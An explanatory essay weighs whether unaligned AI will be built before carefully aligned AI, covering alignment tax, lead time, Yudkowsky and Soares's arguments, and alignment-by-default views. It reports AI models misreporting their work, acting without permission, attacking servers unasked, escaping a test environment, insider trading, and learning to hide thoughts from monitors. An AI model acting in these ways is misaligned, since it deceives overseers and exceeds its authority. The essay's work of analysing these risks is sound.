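# Whether unaligned AI is likelier to be built first than carefully aligned AI

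## What the question is and what it turns on

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Building such a system may take more work than building one that is merely capable. If so, a company that skips the extra work can reach a given level of capability sooner, and the first AI systems powerful enough to do great damage may be unaligned. Researchers have argued for about a decade over how likely this is. Some regard it as the default outcome. Others expect alignment to take little work beyond what makes a system capable, expect careful developers to stay far enough ahead, or hope that everyone will slow down together.

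In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies (the few that build the most capable AI systems) took up the argument in public. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The Indian Express, *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for slower progress the same month, but both companies kept building frontier systems.

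### Alignment, and two ways to develop AI

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motive, not skill. Christiano counts an assistant as aligned but badly informed if it buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. A far more competent assistant that lies about what it bought would not be aligned. He conceded that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear exactly what "trying" means for an AI system.

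Requiring an AI to behave reliably even when unobserved makes the standard stricter, since a system that behaves well only in tests fails it. Pachocki sets the same requirement when he writes that future AIs must hold human values whether or not they believe a human is supervising them. Usage in the field is looser. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three concepts called "alignment" and argues that a measure that promotes one can work against another. Two people who disagree about whether "aligned AI" will come first may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

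Alignment-first development means advancing a system's capabilities only after there is good evidence that the next system will be aligned. For example, a company might pause a training run at a planned point while its staff write down what could go wrong if the run continues, what the safeguards are, and what evidence they have that the safeguards work. The run would resume only if reviewers found the case convincing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, similarly proposes preparing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). The proposal is modelled on the safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases of that standard as an aspiration, not its present practice.

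Momentum-driven development means advancing capabilities as fast as money, chips and rivalry allow, and fixing alignment problems as they appear. In a hypothetical case, a company starts its next training run the week its new chips arrive. Halfway through, an AI agent gets out of its test environment. Because a competitor is due to release a model in a month, the engineers close the gap it used and restart the run the next morning, and they never find out why the agent tried to get out.

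These are the ends of a range, and real companies sit somewhere between them. Pachocki favours a mixture of continued development and coordinated slowdowns, on the principle that development should go as fast as confidence in safety allows, as Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports. Two days after his essay appeared, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. (Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.)

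OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of this mixture. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, but it hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later models from it. The cancellation belongs near the careful end of the range. How careful the further training would be depends on how well OpenAI understands what went wrong the first time.

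How careful a company is depends a good deal on what it accepts as "good evidence". *What is it to solve the alignment problem* says that any safety goal includes how confident developers want to be that their techniques will also work on more capable models. A company that wants to be nearly certain will wait much longer than one that accepts better than even odds, and both may sincerely call themselves careful.

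### Three claims that travel together

The statement that unaligned AI is the likelier outcome usually carries three claims at once:

- alignment takes extra work;
- developers will not do that work unless someone makes them;
- a system built without it will be dangerously misaligned.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

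Developers may be willing to align AI carefully even if it takes extra work. In a 2017 proposition, now on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the alignment problem, gave examples of software whose reliability took extra effort. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and the programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, kept their code small so that they could vet it. Yudkowsky offers these examples as evidence that safety takes longer, but they are also evidence that engineers sometimes choose to take longer. However, neither group was racing for a prize like the one AI companies have in view.

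A developer may be unwilling to do alignment work even when little of it is needed. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the commercial reasons in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A less capable model is worth less to customers, extra development cost discourages investment, and every day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. He points out that these reasons apply even to a company with no competitors. A firm under that pressure might skip even two weeks of alignment work, and might get away with it. But Leike also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that extra training, so in that case the commercial incentive favoured doing the alignment work.

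Unaligned AI could likewise be dangerous even if alignment took little extra work and developers did it voluntarily. Brakes are a small part of the work of building a car, and most carmakers would fit them without a law, but a car without brakes is still deadly. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is a little like this, because no regulator ordered OpenAI to hold the model back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have served users well. This is weak evidence against the claim that developers act only when forced, since OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month before and gave up little by waiting.

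Finally, alignment could take extra work, developers could skip it, and the result could still be tolerable. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his reasons for leaning towards this view. He is more optimistic than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, about how easy it will be to align AI that resembles current systems. He also sees several "saving throws", points at which one thing goes badly and another still prevents disaster.

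The harm misalignment does also depends on how capable the system is. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

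If aligning an AI takes extra work and developers are unwilling to do it, the first system built will be one that nobody tried to align. This is a reason for alarm only if such a system is dangerous. The amount of extra work doesn't matter if no developer does it, since skipping two weeks of work is then as bad as skipping two years. It starts to matter once at least one serious developer is willing to do the work and another is not.

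### Lead and extra time

Take that case: one careful project and one careless rival, both heading for the same level of capability. Three lengths of time decide who arrives first. The extra time, *E*, is how much longer the careful path takes than the careless one from the same starting point. The lead, *L*, is how far ahead of its rival the careful project is. The waiting time, *W*, is how long the rival holds back, by agreement or because a government requires it. The careful project avoids coming second only if

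*E* ≤ *L* + *W*

with a dead heat when the two sides are equal. So a careful project needs a lead at least as long as the extra time, or rivals who also wait, or an extra time close to zero. Some of each will do as well.

In an invented example, the careless path takes 24 months and the careful path takes 30, so the extra time is 6 months. The careful project has a lead of 3 months, meaning it has done 3 months of work when its rival begins. It therefore finishes in month 27 on the rival's calendar, 3 months after the rival. The two would finish together if the careful project had 3 more months of lead, if the rival waited 3 months, if alignment methods halved the extra time, or if each of these three changes contributed one month.

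Yudkowsky's proposition is about *E* alone. He supposes that both projects have the same ideas and similar computing power, which in effect sets the lead to zero, and he holds that the careful path will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For a careless path of 24 months, that means at least 12 extra months, and the careful project in the example would finish at least 9 months late. His careful project is not especially cautious, since it hurries where it can and keeps its chance of success above only 25%. A project could therefore meet his standard of care, win the race, and still be more likely than not to produce an unaligned AI. Raising the chance of success would presumably make *E* longer.

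The inequality treats the race as a single event, but AI companies release one generation of models after another. Leike considers whether alignment needs a fixed amount of work for every new generation, or whether a one-time effort could find a solution that keeps working however capable the systems become. If each generation takes the careful project one extra month, a 3-month lead is gone after three generations, and the project falls behind in the fourth. If the solution is permanent, the project does the extra work only once.

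It also matters what finishing first would achieve. According to AI Impacts, Christiano understands MIRI's standard of success as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. His own aim is to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. On MIRI's standard, a 3-month lead is worth nothing unless the winner can use it to stop everyone else from building unaligned AI. Amodei is more hopeful about a narrow win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

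### The alignment tax

The extra time is one part of the alignment tax, which is whatever additional time or resources an aligned system needs, or performance it loses, relative to an equally capable unaligned one. According to the LessWrong entry on the subject, the tax probably lies between two extremes. At one, alignment sacrifices no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development effort, and time to deployment. Only the last appears directly in the inequality, but lost performance can affect it indirectly, because a company that loses customers to a more capable rival also loses revenue, which makes its lead harder to keep.

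Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it in a talk that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to April 2020. Paying it means that companies and governments accept the burden and do not deploy a system until it is aligned. This requires persuading individual developers, or helping a group of them to coordinate so that they pay together. Reducing it means either researching kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. The tax only has to fall far enough that developers are willing to pay what remains.

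Each response changes a different part of the inequality. A developer that delays on its own to align its AI uses up its lead, and in the example it can delay 3 months but not 6 without being overtaken. If developers delay together, they create waiting time and none of them loses its place. Research that reduces the alignment tax shortens the extra time needed, and publishing the methods shortens it for everybody, including companies that would never have accepted the original delay.

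### What each view relies on

People who expect alignment to arrive along with capability assume that aligning a system takes almost no extra time. They have in mind cases like InstructGPT, where alignment work made the product better for most users, so a company that wanted customers would have done it anyway. A related hope is that AI systems will do most of the alignment research themselves. Leike argues that losing some performance to alignment matters less for these systems, because they don't have to compete in a market. Time still matters, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, someone has to slow down.

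Another group relies on the most careful company also being the most advanced, so that it can use its lead to work on safety. Observers often attribute this strategy to Anthropic, but Amodei rejects the description. He writes that his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practice is possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He grants that the approach works best from the front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) to run its race to the top, and draws others into both races. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals may become less willing to wait, which would offset any lead it gains.

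Amodei's own proposal depends mostly on waiting. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because a company that cannot check whether its rivals are waiting has little reason to wait itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also describes his support for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that China does not overtake America during a slowdown. Without a global agreement, American companies could wait only about as long as America's lead lasts.

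Those who think unaligned AI will come first by default expect alignment to take much extra time, the lead to be small, and rivals not to stop. They could point to the first official reactions to Amodei's essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. But government hostility affects only the last of these three expectations. If alignment took only a few extra weeks, a modest lead would cover the delay without anyone else's agreement. The pessimistic view therefore depends mainly on the claim that alignment takes a long time.

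## The view that unaligned AI comes first by default

Yudkowsky's 2017 proposition in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* is the most exact statement of the claim that alignment takes a long time. It appears with his comments on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across most fields.) He wrote it for people who accepted that an intelligent machine could have bad goals but doubted that preventing this would add much development time. He admitted that he had trouble imagining their objection.

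### How much longer

Yudkowsky claims that, given the same ideas and similar computing power, a careful project with a better than 25% chance of success will ordinarily take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. He means serial time, which is spent on steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it.

If the careless path takes *T* years, the least extra time is therefore the smaller of *T*/2 and 2 years:

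| Careless path | Least extra time | Careful path, at least | Extra time as a share of the careless path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

The two-year limit applies only when the careless path takes more than four years. For a ten-year project the claim is quite modest, since care would add only a fifth to the time. For a one-year project the delay is proportionally large but lasts only six months, and a company well ahead of its rivals could accept that without losing its lead.

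Yudkowsky is describing the ordinary case, so a few lucky exceptions would not refute him. But his claim is stronger than it first appears, because he expects the careful project to take longer even though it needs only an "advanced" AI, which could be less capable than the superintelligence without limits that the careless project has to build.

### Comparisons with other engineering

Yudkowsky first argues that strict demands normally make engineering projects take much longer. He lists six: a system may have to be safe, work in new situations that nobody can test in advance, withstand strong forces, avoid even one catastrophic failure, hold up when powerful optimisation pushes it into unusual states, or match complicated wishes. He says any one of these commonly adds at least half to the development time. He argues that a project facing two or more would need extraordinary luck to avoid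 the delay, and that an advanced AI faces nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky draws examples from many fields. Engineers check space probes with unusual care because nobody can repair them after launch. He says most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Cryptographers put far more effort into securing a channel than an amateur needs to write a cipher he believes is secure. NASA put its nearly bug-free code through several reviews and required formal approval for every part. He guesses that OpenBSD's vetting added much more than 50% to the time each function took. Surgery on people takes longer than equally complex surgery on plants would if surgeons were allowed to kill one plant in ten.

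He adds that AI problems have often turned out harder than people expected, and mentions the story that computer vision was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project. He also cites an experiment in which students forecast a best case and an average case for their own work. The two forecasts were indistinguishable, and the results were usually slightly worse than the students' worst case. Someone who expects alignment to add little time may likewise be describing the best case without realizing it.

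These comparisons are somewhat selective. They come from fields where people already knew that safety was hard, and Yudkowsky gives no example of a safer product that was just as quick to build. Several measure money rather than time. NASA's hundredfold figure is a cost per line of code, and a team can often spend more without finishing later. Others compare two different products, such as a nuclear and a coal power station, instead of one product built with and without care. Cryptography can even support the opposite view. Specialists took a long time to learn how to secure a channel, but a programmer can now add their published work to a product in an afternoon. If alignment methods can be shared in the same way, later careful projects will lose much less time than the first.

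Yudkowsky would answer that his case doesn't rest on any single comparison. He thinks an experienced software manager who knew almost nothing about alignment theory would still doubt that anyone could build a safe, partly superhuman intelligence in only 1.5 times as long as it takes to build one by cutting every corner. He says alignment could be easy in theory and still add 50% to the development time in practice.

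This is a good reason to expect some delay, but it does not establish the figure of 50%. The size of the delay depends on how the projects spend the rest of their time. If both spend most of two years waiting for chips and for training runs to finish, safety work will add a year only if there is a great deal of it, or if it forces the careful project to repeat some of those runs.

### Where the time would go

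His second argument is that the careful project would spend the extra months strengthening every part of its system, because a team that does not fully understand its system cannot know which part will fail. The Space Shuttle's engineers did not know in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, would be the part that behaved unexpectedly. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that builders with incomplete knowledge succeed by building far more strongly than they need to.

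Some of the delays he expects come from monitoring the AI. The careful team builds tools to inspect the AI's reasoning, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to look for problems in the first. People approve every major action, so the system can't act faster than they can review. Before the AI acts, programmers question it at length about what it expects to happen, while colleagues examine its internal workings.

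Other delays come from things the team refuses to do. It does not use huge neural networks in places where it needs to understand exactly what the system is doing. It lets the AI optimise only small parts of itself, so it has to do by hand much of what a careless project would leave to the AI. It does not rent Amazon's computers, because it does not trust Amazon with the code. When something strange happens, the team stops until it knows why, whereas a careless team would keep trying patches until the system ran again.

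Yudkowsky does not insist on these particular items. He expects anyone with a real plan for alignment to have their own list, and he expects one of the important ideas on it to take 500% more work than planned. This makes his position harder to test, because even if a critic showed that every delay he names is short, he could still say that a different list will turn out to matter.

### Why good goals do not come free

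This work would be unnecessary if a sufficiently intelligent system came to want the right things by itself. According to the orthogonality thesis, it wouldn't necessarily do so, because almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. In a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky summarized the thesis as "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to be sure what he was agreeing to.

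The reasoning behind the thesis is that intelligence helps an agent find ways to achieve its goals and correct its beliefs, but gives it no reason to replace those goals. Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated this with an insect-like alien attracted to hard exoskeletons. The alien might have the technology to make itself prefer soft human skin, but it wouldn't want to use it, because the change would be no improvement by its present tastes.

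The thesis shows only that a very intelligent system could have bad goals. How likely that is depends on how developers give a system its goals. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that training by trial and error could produce bad ones. If human judges reward an AI for good answers, it could learn either to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the judge will believe. Giving the answer the judge will believe earns as much reward when the judge is right and more when the judge is mistaken, so over time the training favours it.

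Cold Takes concludes that disaster is likely by default, explicitly assuming that developers take no specific countermeasures. The conclusion therefore applies to careless projects and does not cover how long the countermeasures would take.

Today's chatbots mostly try to help, and an interviewer on the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, president of MIRI, why this should not reassure people. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people today use contraception. Selecting for a result in one environment did not make humans want that result for its own sake, and training an AI to be helpful might not make it want to help. The analogy shows that this can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can examine a half-trained system and change the training.

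### A failure that nobody can correct

For most software, the quickest way to deal with faults is to release the product and fix whatever breaks. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from fixing them. If he is right, a careful project would have to fix faults before its systems become that powerful, instead of leaving them until after release as other software companies do. This is one reason to expect it to take longer.

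His 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) uses space probes to make the case. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio on Mars. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one to correct the mistake.

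NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and collected in its pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce such a long period of weightlessness. Yudkowsky accepts that experience with earlier probes helped NASA, but it was not enough to prevent this loss.

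The problem is usually called the "first critical try". *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties it to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems have a decisive advantage over humanity. Critics say that developers can learn a lot before then, and commenters on *Irretrievability* collected several such objections. Christiano expects trial and error to teach developers much about alignment. Sam Marks notes that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Carlsmith notes that developers might catch an early takeover attempt and learn from it.

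Defenders of the essay reply that Yudkowsky never denied any of this, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War and used those lessons to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts. In 1940 Germany attacked through a gap in the forts at the Ardennes forest, and France had no second chance.

One commenter objected that historical analogies cannot settle how much of what developers learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. This seems right. Another pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and it worked. Having a single try does not make failure likely, even though it makes failure final. Viking 1 itself had operated on Mars for six years before the fatal update. A third commenter more usefully suggested estimating the danger by comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can notice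 and correct it. By that measure, a gradual rise in capability would help by giving developers more time to correct each mistake.

### From the 2008 chapter to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky (2008) had already made much of this case in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford volume on catastrophes. He argued that if the first AI to pass some threshold decides the future, someone has to build a friendly one at the first attempt, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. He added that unaligned AI might come first even if nobody set out to cut corners, because faster computers reduce the understanding people need to build an AI but don't obviously help make it friendly.

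Yudkowsky's remedy was for researchers to understand what they build. At the end of the chapter he called for building AI as "the exact application of an exact art". He contrasted civil engineers, who choose designs they can understand and allow a safety margin, with alchemists, who could not explain why their recipes should work. He feared that researchers would accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combined system, and would wrongly believe it was friendly.

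Companies now build AI in much the way he feared, by training large neural networks whose reasoning nobody wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from that situation. Its eleventh chapter, on how companies approach alignment, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*). Soares told Clearer Thinking that AIs that do not care about people, and use the world's resources for their own ends, would tend to kill people as a side effect. Adler's review summarises the book as comparing control of a superintelligence to the most difficult space missions, only harder. The book also tells a story of human extinction, though *Resources for Part II* states that the story "isn't a prediction".

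The claim became stronger between 2017 and 2025. Under the 2017 proposition, a careful project with enough time has a fair chance of building an aligned AI, but "anyone" in the book's title includes the careful project. If the stronger claim is right, it hardly matters who finishes first with today's methods, because every company that finishes would build an unaligned AI.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first and third also determine whether aligned AI can be built first. If alignment is moderately hard and developers have several years to practise on weaker systems, the 2017 claim could be true and the book's title false. Critics also complain that no evidence could count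 against the thesis. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists one such critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence against the book, since the trouble it predicts would come from much more powerful systems.

### Which delays apply to trained networks

Several of the delays on Yudkowsky's 2017 list apply to a neural network as much as to any other system. Developers can monitor it, have people approve its actions, test it for longer, and stop when it does something strange. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would require some of this work.

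In refusing to use huge networks at sensitive points, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would assemble an AI from parts. A frontier model today is largely one huge network. A project that kept his rule would have to find another way to build AI, which could take far longer than two extra years. Dropping the rule would save that time but give up the understanding it was meant to protect. His limit on self-optimisation has become more relevant, because a company that lets AI agents do its research unsupervised will probably move faster than one whose staff check each result.

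The objection about hand-designed systems applies less to Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017, because he assumed large neural networks trained as a whole with a lot of reinforcement learning. He imagined a company that could have its AI recursively improving itself within a year if it were reckless, and asked what might force the company to stop and redesign or retrain the system.

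The company might want an alarm for certain kinds of thought, for example, but find that those thoughts arise from many scattered parts of the network. It might discover that the AI's objectives differ from the company's, but be able to set objectives only through rewards that require a great deal of data. Outsiders might be able to trick the AI into revealing secrets, and preventing this could take many months. Parts of the system that kept one another in balance might stop doing so as the AI became more capable.

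Soares warned against fixing only the symptoms. If a team removes whatever sets off its alarms but leaves the cause, the alarms eventually stop while the system is still dangerous. Finding the cause takes longer, which gives a team under pressure a reason not to look for it.

Parts of the list are out of date. Soares worried that an AI might be unable to put its questions into terms people could understand, or might struggle to learn human concepts, but language models now do both fairly well. His worry about trickery is more relevant today, since users still find prompts that make models break their rules.

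When he published the list, Soares called it narrow and said the real difficulty was "earlier and more embarrassing". Developers have a mass of numbers and a few tools that show glimpses of what the system is thinking. If a glimpse reveals a plan to kill everyone, they do not know how to remove the plan. They could train the AI until the tool no longer shows it, but this might only teach the AI to do such thinking where the tool cannot detect it.

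Soares answers the objection by arguing that trained networks make alignment even slower, because nobody understands them well enough to repair them. This is a serious reply, but it means the case needs a different kind of evidence. We can't infer much from experience with rockets and operating systems about how soon researchers will learn to read and repair a neural network. If they learn quickly, much of the extra time disappears, but otherwise 50% is far too low an estimate of it.

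### More than a year of lead

A note published with Soares's list gives the conditions he and Yudkowsky think a careful group would have to meet to come first. It would have to be highly safety-conscious, have enough resources to hope to reach AGI with "more than a year of lead time", counting ideas it had not published, and have enough secrecy and security to keep that lead. Otherwise, they expect less careful groups to overtake it and destroy the world.

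If the company in Soares's scenario ran into three problems, one after another, and each took four months to fix, it would use up a one-year lead. Under Yudkowsky's proposition, a one-year lead covers the minimum extra time only if the careless path takes two years or less. A four-year path would require a two-year lead. The two claims are compatible if the lead is measured near the end of development, as it is in Soares's scenario, where the reckless path has at most a year left.

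Even a long lead might not be enough. According to the same note, attempts to align systems as opaque as current ones will probably fail, and a developer would probably need to have spent the preceding years working towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. A company that built the same opaque networks as its rivals could be a year ahead of them near the end and still have started that work too late.

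## The view that alignment arrives along with capability

Yudkowsky and Soares treat alignment as separate work that a company can do or skip. Other researchers doubt that a company could skip it. If an AI can't become much more useful without also getting better at doing what people intend, a company that neglected alignment would save little time and end up with a worse product.

Nicholas Decker states this view most bluntly in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026). Decker, who writes about economics, thinks that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one" and sees no difference in kind between telling an AI to write a program and telling it not to kill everybody. Most people who share his optimism make much weaker claims.

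### Learning values from human text

A language model is first trained to predict text that people wrote. Some of these predictions, such as how a jury will react to a confession, are easier with knowledge of what people care about. A model that predicts well has therefore probably learned a good deal about human values before anyone tries to teach them to it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worked out a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He first considered a simulation of every molecule in a person. It would predict the person's behaviour and contain their values somewhere, but nobody could find those values or give them to another system as a goal. Neural networks seem easier to work with, since some trained only to predict have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

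Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that includes only the information about a thing that matters at a distance. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to anything far away, so a network that can't track them all should ignore them. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction and that it includes human values, much as the concept of a tree includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that neural networks and similar systems would develop a simple internal representation of human values just from learning to predict.

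Wentworth was much less confident that the AI would then act on those values. Developers train it with feedback about what people want, and the feedback is always somewhat wrong. An AI could score well by using the representation of human values it already has, or by working out how the developers produce the feedback, mistakes included, and aiming at that instead. Wentworth hoped that it would use the existing representation as long as the feedback was too noisy for the AI to learn its flaws. But the feedback also has to be accurate enough to point to human values, and he warned that there might be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

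He put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20% if the first stage worked. Multiplying by the 70% chance for the first stage gives 7–14%, and he estimated about 10% for the whole path. He roughly halved that for the long run, because the AI would have to align its successors while nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself. He therefore considered alignment by default unlikely, though his essay is the one most closely associated with the phrase.

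The first stage has gone better than many people expected. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether an AI could ever understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of that period, had mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that training on human text now produces something that "understands human values fairly innately".

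An aligned AI must care about human welfare as well as understand what people value. A swindler may know what his victims care about better than their friends do. There is also reason to expect training to produce knowledge more easily than good motives. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will get chemistry questions wrong, and training will correct it, but an AI indifferent to human welfare can get every chemistry question right. Optimists answer that developers choose what to reward and can penalize cruel answers as readily as wrong ones. This works for the situations that developers think to include and can judge correctly.

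In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution that Soares used to explain how training for one thing can produce a desire for another. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly. Modern AI systems are trained on data that contains human values, and can form concepts of them. Pope's reply removes one reason to expect failure. However, a model that has a concept of kindness also has a concept of pleasing whoever marks its answers, and training could strengthen either.

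### Training for usefulness

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor product. If a user types a question, the model may respond with more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions. To sell the model, a developer has to train it to work out what the user wants and do it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug disobeys its user and does bad work, so training it not to do this makes it both more aligned and more useful.

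Garriga-Alonso relies heavily on this in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025). According to the older theory, harder training on imperfect rewards should make a model care about the rewards instead of what its developers had in mind. He sees the reverse. Companies have used more and more reinforcement learning, and in his view their models have only become better at following developers' intentions. He thinks that much apparent misconduct is a bad guess about what people want. In one experiment, an AI stock trader bought shares on inside information after a colleague told it that everyone was counting on it. When its instructions strongly discouraged this, it almost never did so. (An employer might still worry about a trader who has to be told.)

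He was "fairly convinced" that models learn both good and bad from human text, and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good. That December he quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control, he told Transformer.

Nora Belrose and Pope made a somewhat different case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They think developers have far better ways of controlling an AI than anyone has of controlling a person, so their case does not depend on alignment arriving automatically with capability. Developers can adjust the network's internal numbers directly, decide what it sees, and run as many experiments on it as they like. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they add that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next.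 Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which he thinks is much too low.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a more brain-like AI might behave, objected that such an AI could reach an important conclusion without new input, as a physicist can while lying in bed. Controlling what it sees, he argued, would therefore give developers only limited control over what it thinks. He added that it would keep learning after release, so tests of last week's version might not apply to this week's. Belrose replied that developers can cut the AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state, and that they can let it keep learning during the tests.

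These are good answers for an AI whose explanations people have the time and knowledge to check. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at Redwood Research, accepted that each generation could pass alignment on to the next if it made sure its successor was aligned. He did not think it would be enough to stop the successor from doing harm while getting useful work out of it. If every AI smarter than people were secretly hostile, for instance, this approach might work until the tasks became too hard for people to oversee.

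### What customers will pay for

Suppose several travel agencies use chatbots built on one company's language model. If a bot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and a regulator may fine it. So even if nobody involved cares about safety for its own sake, the agencies will pay for a safer model, and the company that supplies it can charge more.

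Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model around this example. An upstream provider owns the language model, and two or more downstream firms, such as the agencies, use it to make competing products. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm adds its own safety training, then decides how much to produce. The firms bear all the cost of accidents, so the provider gains from safety only through its fees. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable as well gives similar results.

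A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*, with *N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

*a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much imperfect safety training adds to it. *N* is the effective amount of safety training, which combines the firm's own data, *k*, with the provider's, *n*. A larger *β* means that extra data reduces accidents faster. *ρ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data, which fits the firm's business less well. If *ρ* is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own.

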